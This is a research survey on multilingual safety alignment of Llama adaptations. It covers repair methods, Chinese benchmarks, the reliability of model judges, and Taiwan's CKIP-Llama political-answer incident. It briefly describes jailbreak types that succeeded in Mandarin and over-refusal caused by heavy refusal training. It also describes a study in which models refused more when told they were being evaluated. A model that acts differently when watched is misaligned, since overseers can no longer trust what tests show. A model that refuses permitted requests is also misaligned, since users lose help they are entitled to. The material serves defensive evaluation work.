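A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still recognise them as harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still identify harmful requests from the model's internal state after benign fine-tuning has weakened refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also distinguishes recognising harm from acting on it. If this holds for training on a new language, a repair only has to make the model act on what it already recognises, which should take less data than teaching it what is harmful.

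### Adapted models compared with Meta's originals

The most direct comparisons with Meta's original models come from Basque and Kazakh rather than Chinese. The nearest evidence for Chinese comes from Huang and colleagues, whose retrained Llama 2-Chat model lost some of its protection against requests about crime and privacy.

Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025), in *Qorǵau*, tested twelve models on 3,786 questions in Kazakh and 4,383 in Russian. They translated most of the questions from a Chinese safety test, replaced Chinese names and history with local ones, and wrote others about Kazakhstan and Russia. GPT-4o judged the answers. Three of the models are Kazakh adaptations of Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, with Meta's chat models for comparison.

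| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 | 15.3 | 1.7 |
| KazLLM 8B | 25.2 | 22.0 | 5.5 |
| Sherkala-Chat 8B | 12.9 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 4.3 |
| KazLLM 70B | 11.9 | 12.5 | 2.8 |

KazLLM 8B did worse than Meta's 8B model in all three languages, and its unsafe rate in English was three times as high. KazLLM 70B did no worse than Meta's 70B model. The same institute made both, so the larger model may have lost less of its safety training because of its size, as the 70B model did in Basque. Sherkala-Chat, whose developers added their own safety training, roughly matched Meta's 8B model in Kazakh and Russian.

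The comparison doesn't prove that further training made KazLLM 8B refuse less often. ISSAI (2026), the Kazakh institute that built it, describes both KazLLM models as based on the Llama 3.1 architecture, which could mean that ISSAI started from either the base model or the chat model. If it started from the base model, the high unsafe rate reflects missing rather than weakened safety training.

The test may also overstate how safe Meta's models are in Kazakh. Goloburda and colleagues suspect that models often failed to understand a Kazakh question and gave vague general information, which counted as safe. An adaptation that improves a model's Kazakh could therefore raise its unsafe rate without weakening any refusals. This can't explain KazLLM 8B's result in English, because Meta's model already understands English well.

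Differences of a point or two mean little here, because GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with human raters on about 90 percent of the answers they checked. About two thirds of the unsafe Kazakh answers from Llama 3.1 8B concerned topics specific to Kazakhstan, such as its politics and contested history. The judge applied local standards to these answers, and refusals learned in English can't be expected to cover such topics.

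Defne, a Turkish adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B, did well on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that people translated into nine other languages. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) reports that it gave unsafe answers 0.3 to 7.4 percent of the time across six languages, including 2.9 percent in Turkish and 0.9 percent in Chinese. A later study reported a MultiJail rate of 20.3 percent in Chinese for Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, but it also counted irrelevant answers as failures, so the two Chinese figures don't show that Turkish training made the model safer.

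Adapting a model to a new language evidently doesn't have to ruin its ability to refuse harmful requests. Since the damage can appear in English too, developers should test the adapted model in both English and the new language, and compare it with the model it started from.

### Adding safety data

The simplest precaution is to mix safety examples into the adaptation data, just as developers mix in English text to prevent forgetting. Neuwinger and colleagues' mix of refusals and helpful answers made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct much safer, but their full recipe also made it worse at maths.

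Training on too many refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests, and how many is too many varies by model. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes DPO training on pairs in which the preferred answers were refusals. After 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused up to 35 percent of the prompts in a large set of harmless requests and 70 percent in a harder set. Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20 percent of both sets after only about 4,000 examples, while Qwen2.5 72B's refusal rate stayed fairly stable even with the largest number of examples.

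English examples alone may not be enough to repair safety training in another language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains the parts of a model that carry safety behaviour across languages. It found that data in well-resourced languages contained useful safety knowledge, but this knowledge did not transfer reliably without some text in the target languages. The method kept refusals of harmless requests close to the original level.

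Developers can also train a model on refusals copied from a stronger one, but this can make the model easier to attack. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who used LoRA to train open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered refusals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues thought ambiguous refusals in borderline cases had confused the smaller models, and found that removing these refusals reduced the damage.

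### Matching the English reward gap

Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO) uses a model's behaviour in English as the standard for its other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start with pairs of answers to a harmful question $x$, one safe ($y_w$) and one unsafe ($y_l$). They measure how strongly the model prefers the safe answer:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

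Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is an average per token. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this reward gap averaged 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as likely as one of the unsafe answer. The gap was 0.36 in Chinese, or 1.4 times as likely, and 0.04 in Bengali, which is almost no preference. On the same questions, the model's unsafe rates were 9 percent in English, 22 percent in Chinese and 55 percent in Bengali. The gap is only loosely related to the unsafe rate, since Korean had a gap of 0.29, close to that of Chinese, but an unsafe rate of 50 percent.

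The training then works like this:

1. A frozen copy of the original model measures the gap for the English version of a pair.
2. The model in training measures the gap for the translated version.
3. Training adjusts the weights to bring the translated gap closer to the English one.
4. A penalty keeps the model's internal state on English prompts, $h$, close to its original value.

The loss combines the last two steps:

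$$L = \left(\beta\,\text{RG}_{\text{target}} - \text{RG}_{\text{English}}\right)^2 + \left\lVert h - h_{\text{original}} \right\rVert^2$$

The number $\beta$ scales the gap in the target language. The method needs little data. Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English pairs into six languages with Google Translate, which gave 700 pairs including the originals. The next table shows the percentage of MultiJail prompts for which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed to give a relevant refusal.

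| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

With the same pairs, DPO did nearly as well in Chinese but barely helped in Swahili. MPO had little effect on general ability. Average scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 45.4 to 44.7 percent outside English, and maths scores rose. Such tests contain few harmless requests that look dangerous, so they probably wouldn't show an increase in over-refusal.

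The method depends on a good source language. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap instead of the English gap as the target, the average failure rate rose from 31.9 to 58.2 percent.

### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

Self-distillation needs translated questions but no answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that uses one model as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful question only in the target language. The teacher, a frozen copy, also receives the question in English, with an instruction to reason in English and then answer in the target language. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to respond as if it had received the question in English.

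Most tokens in a refusal matter less than the few that commit the model to refusing. Qin and colleagues therefore give each token a weight:

$$w = w_T \times \left(1 - p_S(y^*)\right)$$

Here $y^*$ is the teacher's preferred token, $w_T$ measures the teacher's confidence from 0 to 1, and $p_S$ is the probability the student gives that token. If $w_T$ is 0.9 and the student gives the token a 20 percent chance, the weight is 0.72. If the student gives it a 95 percent chance, the weight falls to 0.045.

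Qin and colleagues trained models on questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. They also trained the same models with other methods. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, in percent. Failures on MultiJail include unsafe and invalid answers.

| Training | Failures on MultiJail | Multilingual knowledge | Multilingual maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 48.2 | 56.0 |
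| Instruction tuning on safe answers | 8.5 | 17.7 | 20.8 |
| DPO | 8.4 | 41.5 | 53.1 |
| MPO | 11.8 | 47.9 | 54.3 |
| Self-distillation | 2.0 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Self-distillation, teacher given ready-made refusals | 11.6 | 18.6 | 30.7 |

Self-distillation made the model safest and barely lowered its score on the knowledge test. It also worked in languages outside the training data, cutting the failure rate in Swahili from 69.5 to 4.1 percent.

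Instruction tuning on safe answers also made the model much safer, but its knowledge score fell below the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because it stopped giving usable answers to many questions, possibly by refusing too often. Showing the teacher ready-made refusals did similar damage. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student then learns a shortcut instead of the reasoning behind a refusal. Developers therefore have good reason to be wary of training on many stock refusals.

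The failure rate also depends on how well a model writes the language. Qwen3 8B still failed on 63.8 percent of Swahili prompts after self-distillation, but only 6.7 percent of its answers were unsafe, and the other failures were invalid answers.

Qin and colleagues also tried Chinese instead of English as the teacher's language for Qwen3 8B. Failures fell from 21.7 percent to 11.8 percent with Chinese and to 10.0 percent with English. A developer could therefore try the method with whichever language the model refuses in most reliably.

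### Editing a small set of weights

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, edit a model's weights without training it. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and pick out the "safety neurons", the small share of units that respond most differently to the two. They then calculate a change to the weights feeding those neurons, so that harmful prompts in another language activate them the way harmful English prompts do.

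The calculation finds the weight change $\Delta W$ that makes this sum smallest:

$$\lVert X_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

$X_{\text{harm}}$ contains the inputs to the neurons for harmful prompts in the other language, and $D$ is the difference between the English activations and the current ones. The second term limits changes on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The weights $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of these limits. The edit must also have low rank, as in LoRA. The problem has an exact solution that can be computed in one pass from a small set of translated prompts.

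Liang and colleagues tested the edit on small Llama 3.2 and Qwen models in eight languages. The table shows how many of 313 harmful prompts the two Llama models answered unsafely before and after the edit. A Qwen safety model judged the answers.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 61 → 27 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
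| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 9 → 3 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |

The edit more than halved unsafe answers in Chinese but left many in Bengali and slightly increased them in Hebrew. On average, combining the edit with MPO worked better than either method alone, and it reduced the 1B model's unsafe Bengali answers to 96.

General scores barely changed after the edit. The 1B model's knowledge test result is weak evidence of this, because its score was only 26.5 percent before the edit and had little room to fall. The results also depend heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Leaving out one of the two kinds lowered the 1B model's maths score from 18.4 to 11.0 percent, and leaving out the other lowered it to 0.1 percent.

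### Would these repairs work on an adapted model?

The experiments with MPO, self-distillation and sparse editing all used the original developers' models. All three methods copy safety behavior from a language in which the model already refuses harmful requests well, usually English. If adapting a model to a new language has weakened its English refusals, the methods would copy those weaker refusals.

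Qin and colleagues found evidence of this risk in an experiment where they gradually updated the teacher with the student's weights instead of freezing it. At the fastest update rate, Qwen3 8B failed on 35.5 percent of MultiJail prompts, up from 21.7 percent at the start.

A developer could try using Meta's original chat model as the source instead. This should be easy with MPO, which needs only one number from the English model for each pair. Self-distillation compares probabilities token by token, so the teacher and student would need the same vocabulary, and a simple swap wouldn't work for models with added Chinese tokens. The original model may also write worse Chinese than the adapted model, which could then learn the original's mistakes along with its refusals.

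Methods that transplant weights have more direct support. The chat vector made already adapted Chinese models safer, though they sometimes replied in the wrong language. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Shin and Hwang, who identified the layers most important for safety in a well-aligned model and moved them into a model specialised in a low-resource language. Without further training, the combined model did better on MultiJail and kept its general performance.

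## How is alignment measured in Chinese, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Developers test Chinese models for exam knowledge, helpfulness, safety and fit with local norms, and often call all of these alignment. A model can do well on one and badly on another. The scores are most useful for comparing two models tested exactly the same way. A single safety score is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the prompts, the scoring rules and, usually, a model judge. In a joint test by national AI safety institutes, the model judge disagreed with human raters on about one Mandarin answer in ten.

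### The main Chinese tests

| Test | What it measures | Size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Exam knowledge | 13,948 questions in 52 subjects | Share of correct options |
| CMMLU | Exam knowledge, some of it specific to China | About 11,500 questions in 67 subjects | Share of correct options |
| AlignBench | Helpfulness | 683 open questions in eight categories | Model judge, 1 to 10 |
| SafetyPrompts | Safety | 100,000 prompts | Model judge |
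| SafetyBench | Knowledge of what is safe | 11,435 questions in Chinese and English | Share of correct options |
| Flames | Safety and Chinese values | 2,251 adversarial prompts | Human raters or a trained scoring model |
| Chinese Do-Not-Answer | Safety and over-refusal | 3,042 questions | Model judge |
| CValues | Safety and social responsibility | 2,100 prompts | Human raters, with a multiple-choice version |

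C-Eval's questions range from middle school level to professional exams. A typical chemistry question asks in what ratio to mix an acid of pH 2 and an alkali of pH 13 to reach pH 11 (9 to 1). CMMLU works the same way but includes subjects such as Chinese driving rules and food culture, where the correct answer may apply only in China.

AlignBench includes writing, logic, maths, role play and Chinese culture. The judge scores each answer alongside a reference answer, which makes it harder for a fluent but wrong answer to score well. Most other helpfulness tests are smaller or less independent. BELLE's test, for example, resembled the project's own training data.

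Despite their similar names, the safety tests measure different things. SafetyBench includes questions such as whether a given sentence is offensive. A model can answer these correctly and still write offensive sentences on request, so the test measures whether a model recognises harm, not whether it refuses. SafetyPrompts contains open-ended requests from eight ordinary risk areas, such as insults and crime, along with six kinds of attack.

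The Chinese Do-Not-Answer set has three versions of each of its 1,014 risky questions: the direct question, one that disguises the intent, and a harmless one that sounds risky. For example, a question about making a bomb might be paired with one about making a bath bomb. The harmless versions make it one of the few Chinese tests that would detect a model that refuses everything.

Flames and CValues come closest to measuring how well a model's answers fit local norms. Flames's morality category includes Chinese values such as social harmony. Specialists in fields such as law and psychology wrote 800 of the CValues prompts, and a good answer to these has to be considerate and responsible as well as harmless. Some Chinese tests also cover political content, where a regulator and a user may disagree about what a good answer is.

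A model's score depends as much on how hard the prompts are as on their subject. When Flames came out in 2023, GPT-4 gave harmless answers to only 39 percent of the prompts in Flames, and Claude, the best model tested, to 63 percent. Chinese Alpaca had scored about 90 out of 100 for "ethics" the same year, on a much easier test.

### How Llama-based models score

Exam scores are the easiest results to find for Chinese Llama models. Cui and colleagues published these percentages for the models they built on Llama 2. Guessing would score 25%.

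| Model | C-Eval, no examples | C-Eval, five examples | CMMLU, no examples | CMMLU, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese LLaMA-2 7B | 30.3 | 34.2 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| Chinese LLaMA-2 13B | 38.0 | 41.6 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Chinese Alpaca-2 7B | 40.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| Chinese Alpaca-2 13B | 42.6 | 44.0 | 43.2 | 45.5 |

The two exams give almost the same scores, so a developer learns little from running both. ChatGPT scored 54.4 on C-Eval in June 2023, well above all four models.

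C-Eval has since become too easy to distinguish between good models. Even Qwen2 7B, a small model from 2024, scored above 80. The COIG-P team still used AlignBench in 2025 to compare preference datasets. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for China's minority languages, still cites CMMLU and AlignBench. It also cites CHiSafetyBench, a newer Chinese safety test with both multiple-choice and open questions.

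Much of the recent research on refusals in Chinese, including MultiJail and MSafeTemp, uses prompts translated from English. Translation lets researchers compare languages, but as a result, the best-documented safety results for Llama in Chinese come from tests that were not written for Chinese users.

### An ethics score of 90

Cui and colleagues tested Chinese Alpaca on 200 prompts in ten categories, one of them called ethics. GPT-4 rated each answer out of 10, and the team checked the ratings by hand and changed some. They then converted the total for each category to a 100-point scale. The three models they tested scored 89.8, 90.5 and 92.5 for ethics, higher than in almost any other category.

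A score of 90 reflects GPT-4's overall rating of a model's responses, not the percentage of harmful requests the model refused. The instructions to GPT-4 did not mention safety. On the question about making money from network vulnerabilities, two models simply refused and got 8 out of 10. The third refused but also suggested legal ways to earn money, and got 9. A model that simply refused every harmful request might therefore score only 80.

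Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. If the ten categories were equally large, there were 20 ethics prompts. Twenty answers rated 9 would give a score of 90, and so would 18 answers rated 10 and two rated 0 because they helped with a crime.

Cui and colleagues report that all three models responded properly to the illegal requests. But even 20 good answers out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. Cui and colleagues also warn that the scores are comparable only among these three models, and that the models may still produce harmful content. It would be a mistake to quote the score of 90 without those warnings.

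### One model, two exam scores

Scores on multiple-choice exams can vary with who runs the test, even though they look more objective because they need no judge. The 13B Chinese Alpaca scored 30.9 on C-Eval when the exam's organisers ran it and 36.7 when the model's developers did. With 12,342 test questions, chance explains a difference of about one point at most. Neither run included worked examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap either.

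Cui and colleagues put each question into the template they had used for training. They then looked at the probabilities the model gave to the next token and added up those that stood for the same option:

$$p(\text{option } t) = \sum_{y \in V(t)} p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question in its template, and $V(t)$ is the set of tokens that count as option $t$, such as the letter A with and without a space in front. The option with the highest total is the model's answer. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 20 percent, " A" 15 percent and "B" 30 percent. Its answer is A under this rule, because the two A tokens total 35 percent, but B if the tester looks only for the single most likely token.

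Cui and colleagues attribute the higher score to a suitable template and decoding method. The base model they started from scored nearly the same in both runs, with 33.3 in the organisers' and 33.7 in their own. This makes sense, since a base model has not learned to expect a particular template.

The choice of evaluation script therefore reverses the conclusion about instruction tuning. Tuning the 13B model lowered its score from 33.3 to 30.9 in the organisers' results, but raised it from 33.7 to 36.7 in the developers'. Comparing an adapted model's published score with one from another team's script can mislead in the same way, so differences of two or three points between papers mean very little.

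### When inability counts as safety

Zhao and colleagues tested LLaMA in 13 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Vietnamese, after tuning it on 1,000 instructions in each. They translated LLM-Eval, the Chinese instruction test from their vocabulary experiments, and again had GPT-4 score the answers from 0 to 3. The table shows averages over all 13 languages and results after 65,000 instructions.

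| Quality | After 1,000 instructions | After 65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.124 | 1.074 |
| Fluency | 0.776 | 2.377 |
| Informativeness | 0.144 | 1.331 |
| Logical coherence | 0.143 | 1.354 |
| Harmlessness | 2.998 | 2.999 |
| Average | 0.837 | 1.827 |

After 1,000 instructions, the models could hardly answer anything, but their harmlessness scores were almost perfect. In Bengali, they scored 0.046 for accuracy and exactly 3 for harmlessness. Harmlessness accounts for 72 percent of the overall average of 0.837, and the other four qualities alone would average 0.30.

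This is partly because a model that writes nonsense can't give useful help with a crime. The tasks are also mostly harmless, such as summarising a text or writing a poem, so even a capable model with no safety training would get a high score. The harmlessness column therefore can't be used to tell whether a model refuses too often or too rarely.

Some safety tests have rules that count incoherent answers as safe. Upadhyaya and Sikdar, for example, told their judges to treat an answer as safe if it was "incoherent, repetitive, nonsensical", or a refusal. That is defensible if the test is only meant to measure whether a model produces harmful text, but a model could then be rated safe because it has a poor grasp of the language, as could also happen in the Basque and Kazakh tests.

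The remedy is a separate label for unusable answers, like the one Qin and colleagues used in their tests of self-distillation.

### What translation changes

Translation can change what a test measures. The safety institutes' testers found examples in Malay. In a prompt about forging handwriting, the translator used *menyalin*, a neutral word for copying, so a model that helped with the translated request had not failed a test about forgery. In another prompt, the English word "Hello" became "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it was not an English word.

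Misread names can also make scores misleading. Given a Telugu prompt about a Japanese student, one model garbled the student's name and school, then refused to answer, citing a lack of access to private information. The refusal counts as a success, even though the model had not correctly identified the student.

Better translation would fix these errors, but it wouldn't add harms that the English test never covered, such as those involving local law, groups or history. The Kazakh test and MSafeTemp both added local material, which revealed failures that a purely translated test would have missed.

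Chinese-speaking users also differ too much for a mainland test to simply be reused in Hong Kong or Taiwan. Cantonese speakers live under several legal systems, so the Canadian team that prepared the Cantonese prompts for the institutes wrote for Hong Kong, using traditional characters and following Hong Kong's norms. Machine translation kept producing Mandarin and simplified characters, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily.

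### How consistent are model judges across languages?

Almost every score for open-ended answers depends on a model judge. In English, GPT-4 agrees with people on more than 80 percent of comparisons, according to earlier work cited in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, a 2026 survey. The same earlier work found that judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers. The survey identified 650 papers that mention model judges, but only 33 used one as an evaluator in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of those 33 used a single judge and relied on it too heavily.

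Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five tasks in 25 languages, including Chinese. They gave the judges the same correct answers in each language, so a perfect judge would accept all of them. To measure whether a judge reached the same verdict in every language, they used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement between languages and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was about 0.3. Larger judges and judges trained on more languages were not reliably more consistent, and agreement was worst in low-resource languages. Yes-or-no verdicts were more consistent than grades from 1 to 5.

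How bad a kappa of 0.3 is depends on the accuracy. The next table shows question-answering results in 11 languages. The last column follows from the other two by the formula above.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Implied agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.5% | 0.36 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
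| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-3.5 has one of the lowest kappas, even though it would give the same verdict in two languages 96 percent of the time. When a judge accepts nearly every answer, chance agreement is already very high, so a few errors on different questions are enough to push kappa towards zero. Llama 3.3, by contrast, is inconsistent, since it would give different verdicts on nearly a third of the answers. The test also contains no wrong answers, so a judge that accepted everything would look perfect.

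A later experiment, *When Languages Disagree* (2026), checked verdicts against known answers on six datasets. The basic judge did poorly, with accuracy of 49 to 74 percent and kappas between 0.20 and 0.55.

### Do judges recognise harm?

Judging safety is easier when the harm is obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six model judges yes-or-no questions about English answers and their translations into five languages, not including Chinese. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also has a maximum of 1 and corrects for chance.

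Each judge was very consistent across languages in identifying refusals of requests about violence and other clear harms, with alphas of 0.86 to 0.99. Judges were less consistent about whether an answer was culturally sensitive, with alphas of 0.02 to 0.80. Claude Haiku 4.5 also rated most advice in regulated fields such as finance unsafe, while the other judges generally didn't. So a judge may be good enough for counting refusals in Chinese but still measure fit with local norms poorly.

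Comparisons with native speakers support this, though few are independent. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemma model to label refusals in English and five Indian languages. One native speaker per Indian language then reviewed 320 labels. Agreement with the model was high in four languages (kappa 0.85 to 0.91) but lower in Telugu (0.56), where four prompts caused most of the disagreements. The reviewers could see the model's labels, which probably made them more likely to agree.

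Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the majority vote of three judges with human labels on 200 answers in each language, including Chinese, and found about 94 percent agreement on average. This is good evidence for using several judges, although they don't report agreement for Chinese alone.

Translating answers into English to help a judge can change the labels it gives them. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared labels for the original answers with labels for their English translations and found that they matched in 72 to 90 percent of cases. The judge found more harm in some Igbo and Swahili answers after translation. It may have missed harm in the original, or the translation may have made the answers sound worse, and only a native speaker could tell which.

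### Models that know they are being tested

Even a perfect judge can score only the answers a model gives during the test, which may differ from those it gives in ordinary use. Garg and colleagues asked four open models, two of them from the Qwen family, the same 199 harmful questions in English and Indian languages, varying the note placed before each question. When the note said the conversation was a formal safety evaluation, refusals rose by 10.6 percentage points in English and by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages. Refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages also rose, from 6.9 to 11.3 percent.

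Few benchmarks make it this obvious that they are tests, so the usual effect is probably smaller. But even a milder note, stating that a safety team would review the logged conversation, raised the refusal rate by 4.6 points compared with a note that mentioned logging for product improvement. Garg and colleagues did not test Chinese, but their result is a good reason to write test prompts that look like ordinary messages, unlike many translated jailbreak prompts.

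### The safety institutes' joint test

In 2025, a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, ran the most thorough official comparison of automated judges and people across languages. Singapore led the exercise, joined by Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

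The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, but used only part of the set for some languages. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. A third model rated every answer, and human raters then checked its ratings.

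Human raters judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time and the other's 73.7 percent, averaged over languages. Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score. Both were usually slightly safer in English, but every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaks. On privacy, they did worse in English than in several other languages.

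The judge disagreed with the human raters on this share of answers in the six languages where the share was above 5 percent:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The amount of text available in a language does not explain this ranking, since Japanese is at the top and Swahili is below 5 percent. Cantonese was also below 5 percent, but its prompts did not include jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English. The Cantonese figure is therefore not evidence that judges understand Cantonese better than Mandarin.

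When the judge was too lenient, it was usually because an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The human rater considered the answer encouragement, but the judge accepted it because of the warning.

In Mandarin, the models resisted several kinds of jailbreak less than half the time, including attacks that repeat a token or dictate the output format. When a prompt was about taking revenge on drug buyers who hadn't paid, both models objected to the revenge but overlooked the drug dealing. They also sometimes answered Chinese prompts in English.

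Human raters also disagreed. When a model accidentally repeated a password from the prompt, the Chinese rater counted the attack as successful and the English rater did not. Most languages had few raters, and they could see the judge's verdict as they rated, so blind ratings might have shown more disagreement.

A follow-up exercise tested models as agents, which can use tools such as email and file search. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. A developer therefore can't correct a Chinese safety score by assuming that judges always miss some harm.

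The agent exercise, from July 2025, appears to be the network's latest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three joint exercises in total, none of them later. None of the three published results for a Chinese adaptation of Llama.

Developers often care about differences of less than 50 points between models, and the smaller the difference, the more a 10 percent error rate matters. If all the judge's errors in Mandarin went in one direction, they could move an unsafe rate by more than 10 points, which is more than the gap between Llama 3.3 70B's English and Chinese results.

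### What a sound evaluation would contain

A developer who has adapted a Llama model to Chinese mainly needs to know what the adaptation changed. That calls for a comparison with the model it started from, in both Chinese and English, with each model in its proper template. A good evaluation would also have these features:

- Separate scores for knowledge, helpfulness, safety and local norms. An average can rise because of one and hide a fall in another.
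- Prompts written by Chinese speakers for the intended users, as well as translated ones for comparison with English. Both sets should include direct requests, disguised requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
- Separate labels for refusals, safe help, harmful help and unusable answers, with a note of the language of each answer.
- At least two judges from different model families, neither related to the tested model nor to the source of its training data.
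- Native speakers who rate a sample of answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, including some from every harm category. Two people should rate each answer, so that their own disagreement is visible.
- Several phrasings of each request and several runs, since one polite refusal is weak evidence about a persistent user.
- Published prompts, templates, decoding settings and counts, so that others can repeat the test.

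The safety set also has to be large enough to show differences between models. Telling an unsafe rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 435 harmful prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models get the same ones. Chinese Alpaca's ethics score probably came from about 20 prompts.

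## Whose political and cultural views does a Chinese-language model express?

In October 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a test version of a chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online. They had trained Llama 2 further to handle Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. When users asked "Who is our country's leader?", it named Xi Jinping, the president of China. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), it gave the national day as 1 October, which is China's, instead of 10 October, which is Taiwan's. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* reports that it answered "Chinese" when asked its nationality. Academia Sinica took the model offline the same month.

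### Where the answers came from

According to Ting and Chung (2023), in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*, Academia Sinica said that individual researchers had made the model to improve Llama 2's handling of Traditional Chinese, and that it was not an official product. The training data came mostly from Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and the instruction collection COIG. The researcher in charge said that questions about the anthem, the national day and the constitution fell outside the intended use, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations".

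The model wrongly gave 1 October, the National Day of the People's Republic of China, and users reported the same kind of mistake about the anthem and the constitution. Hallucination is a poor explanation, because random errors would not all match the same country.

Of the three sources, COIG is the most likely cause, because the other two contain mainly Taiwanese or international text. Radio Free Asia describes training data converted from Chinese sources. Converting Simplified characters to Traditional ones does not change the content, so "our country" in a mainland author's text still refers to the People's Republic of China (PRC).

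A month later, Lee Yuh-jye of Academia Sinica instead blamed web content from China that was already in Llama 2's training data (Taipei Times, 2023). This is also possible. Chinese made up only 0.13 percent of Llama 2's pretraining documents, but that would still be about 2.6 billion tokens. Asking the original Llama 2 the same questions, or retraining the model without COIG, would help separate the two explanations. None of these accounts mentions either test.

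### How Taiwan chose the data for TAIDE

Taiwan's government already had its own project, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), which the National Science and Technology Council started in April 2023, according to AI Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system to expand applications*. Its first model was adapted from Llama 2. When Meta released Llama 3 a year after TAIDE began, the team adapted it in four days, according to NCHC, the national computing centre involved in the project.

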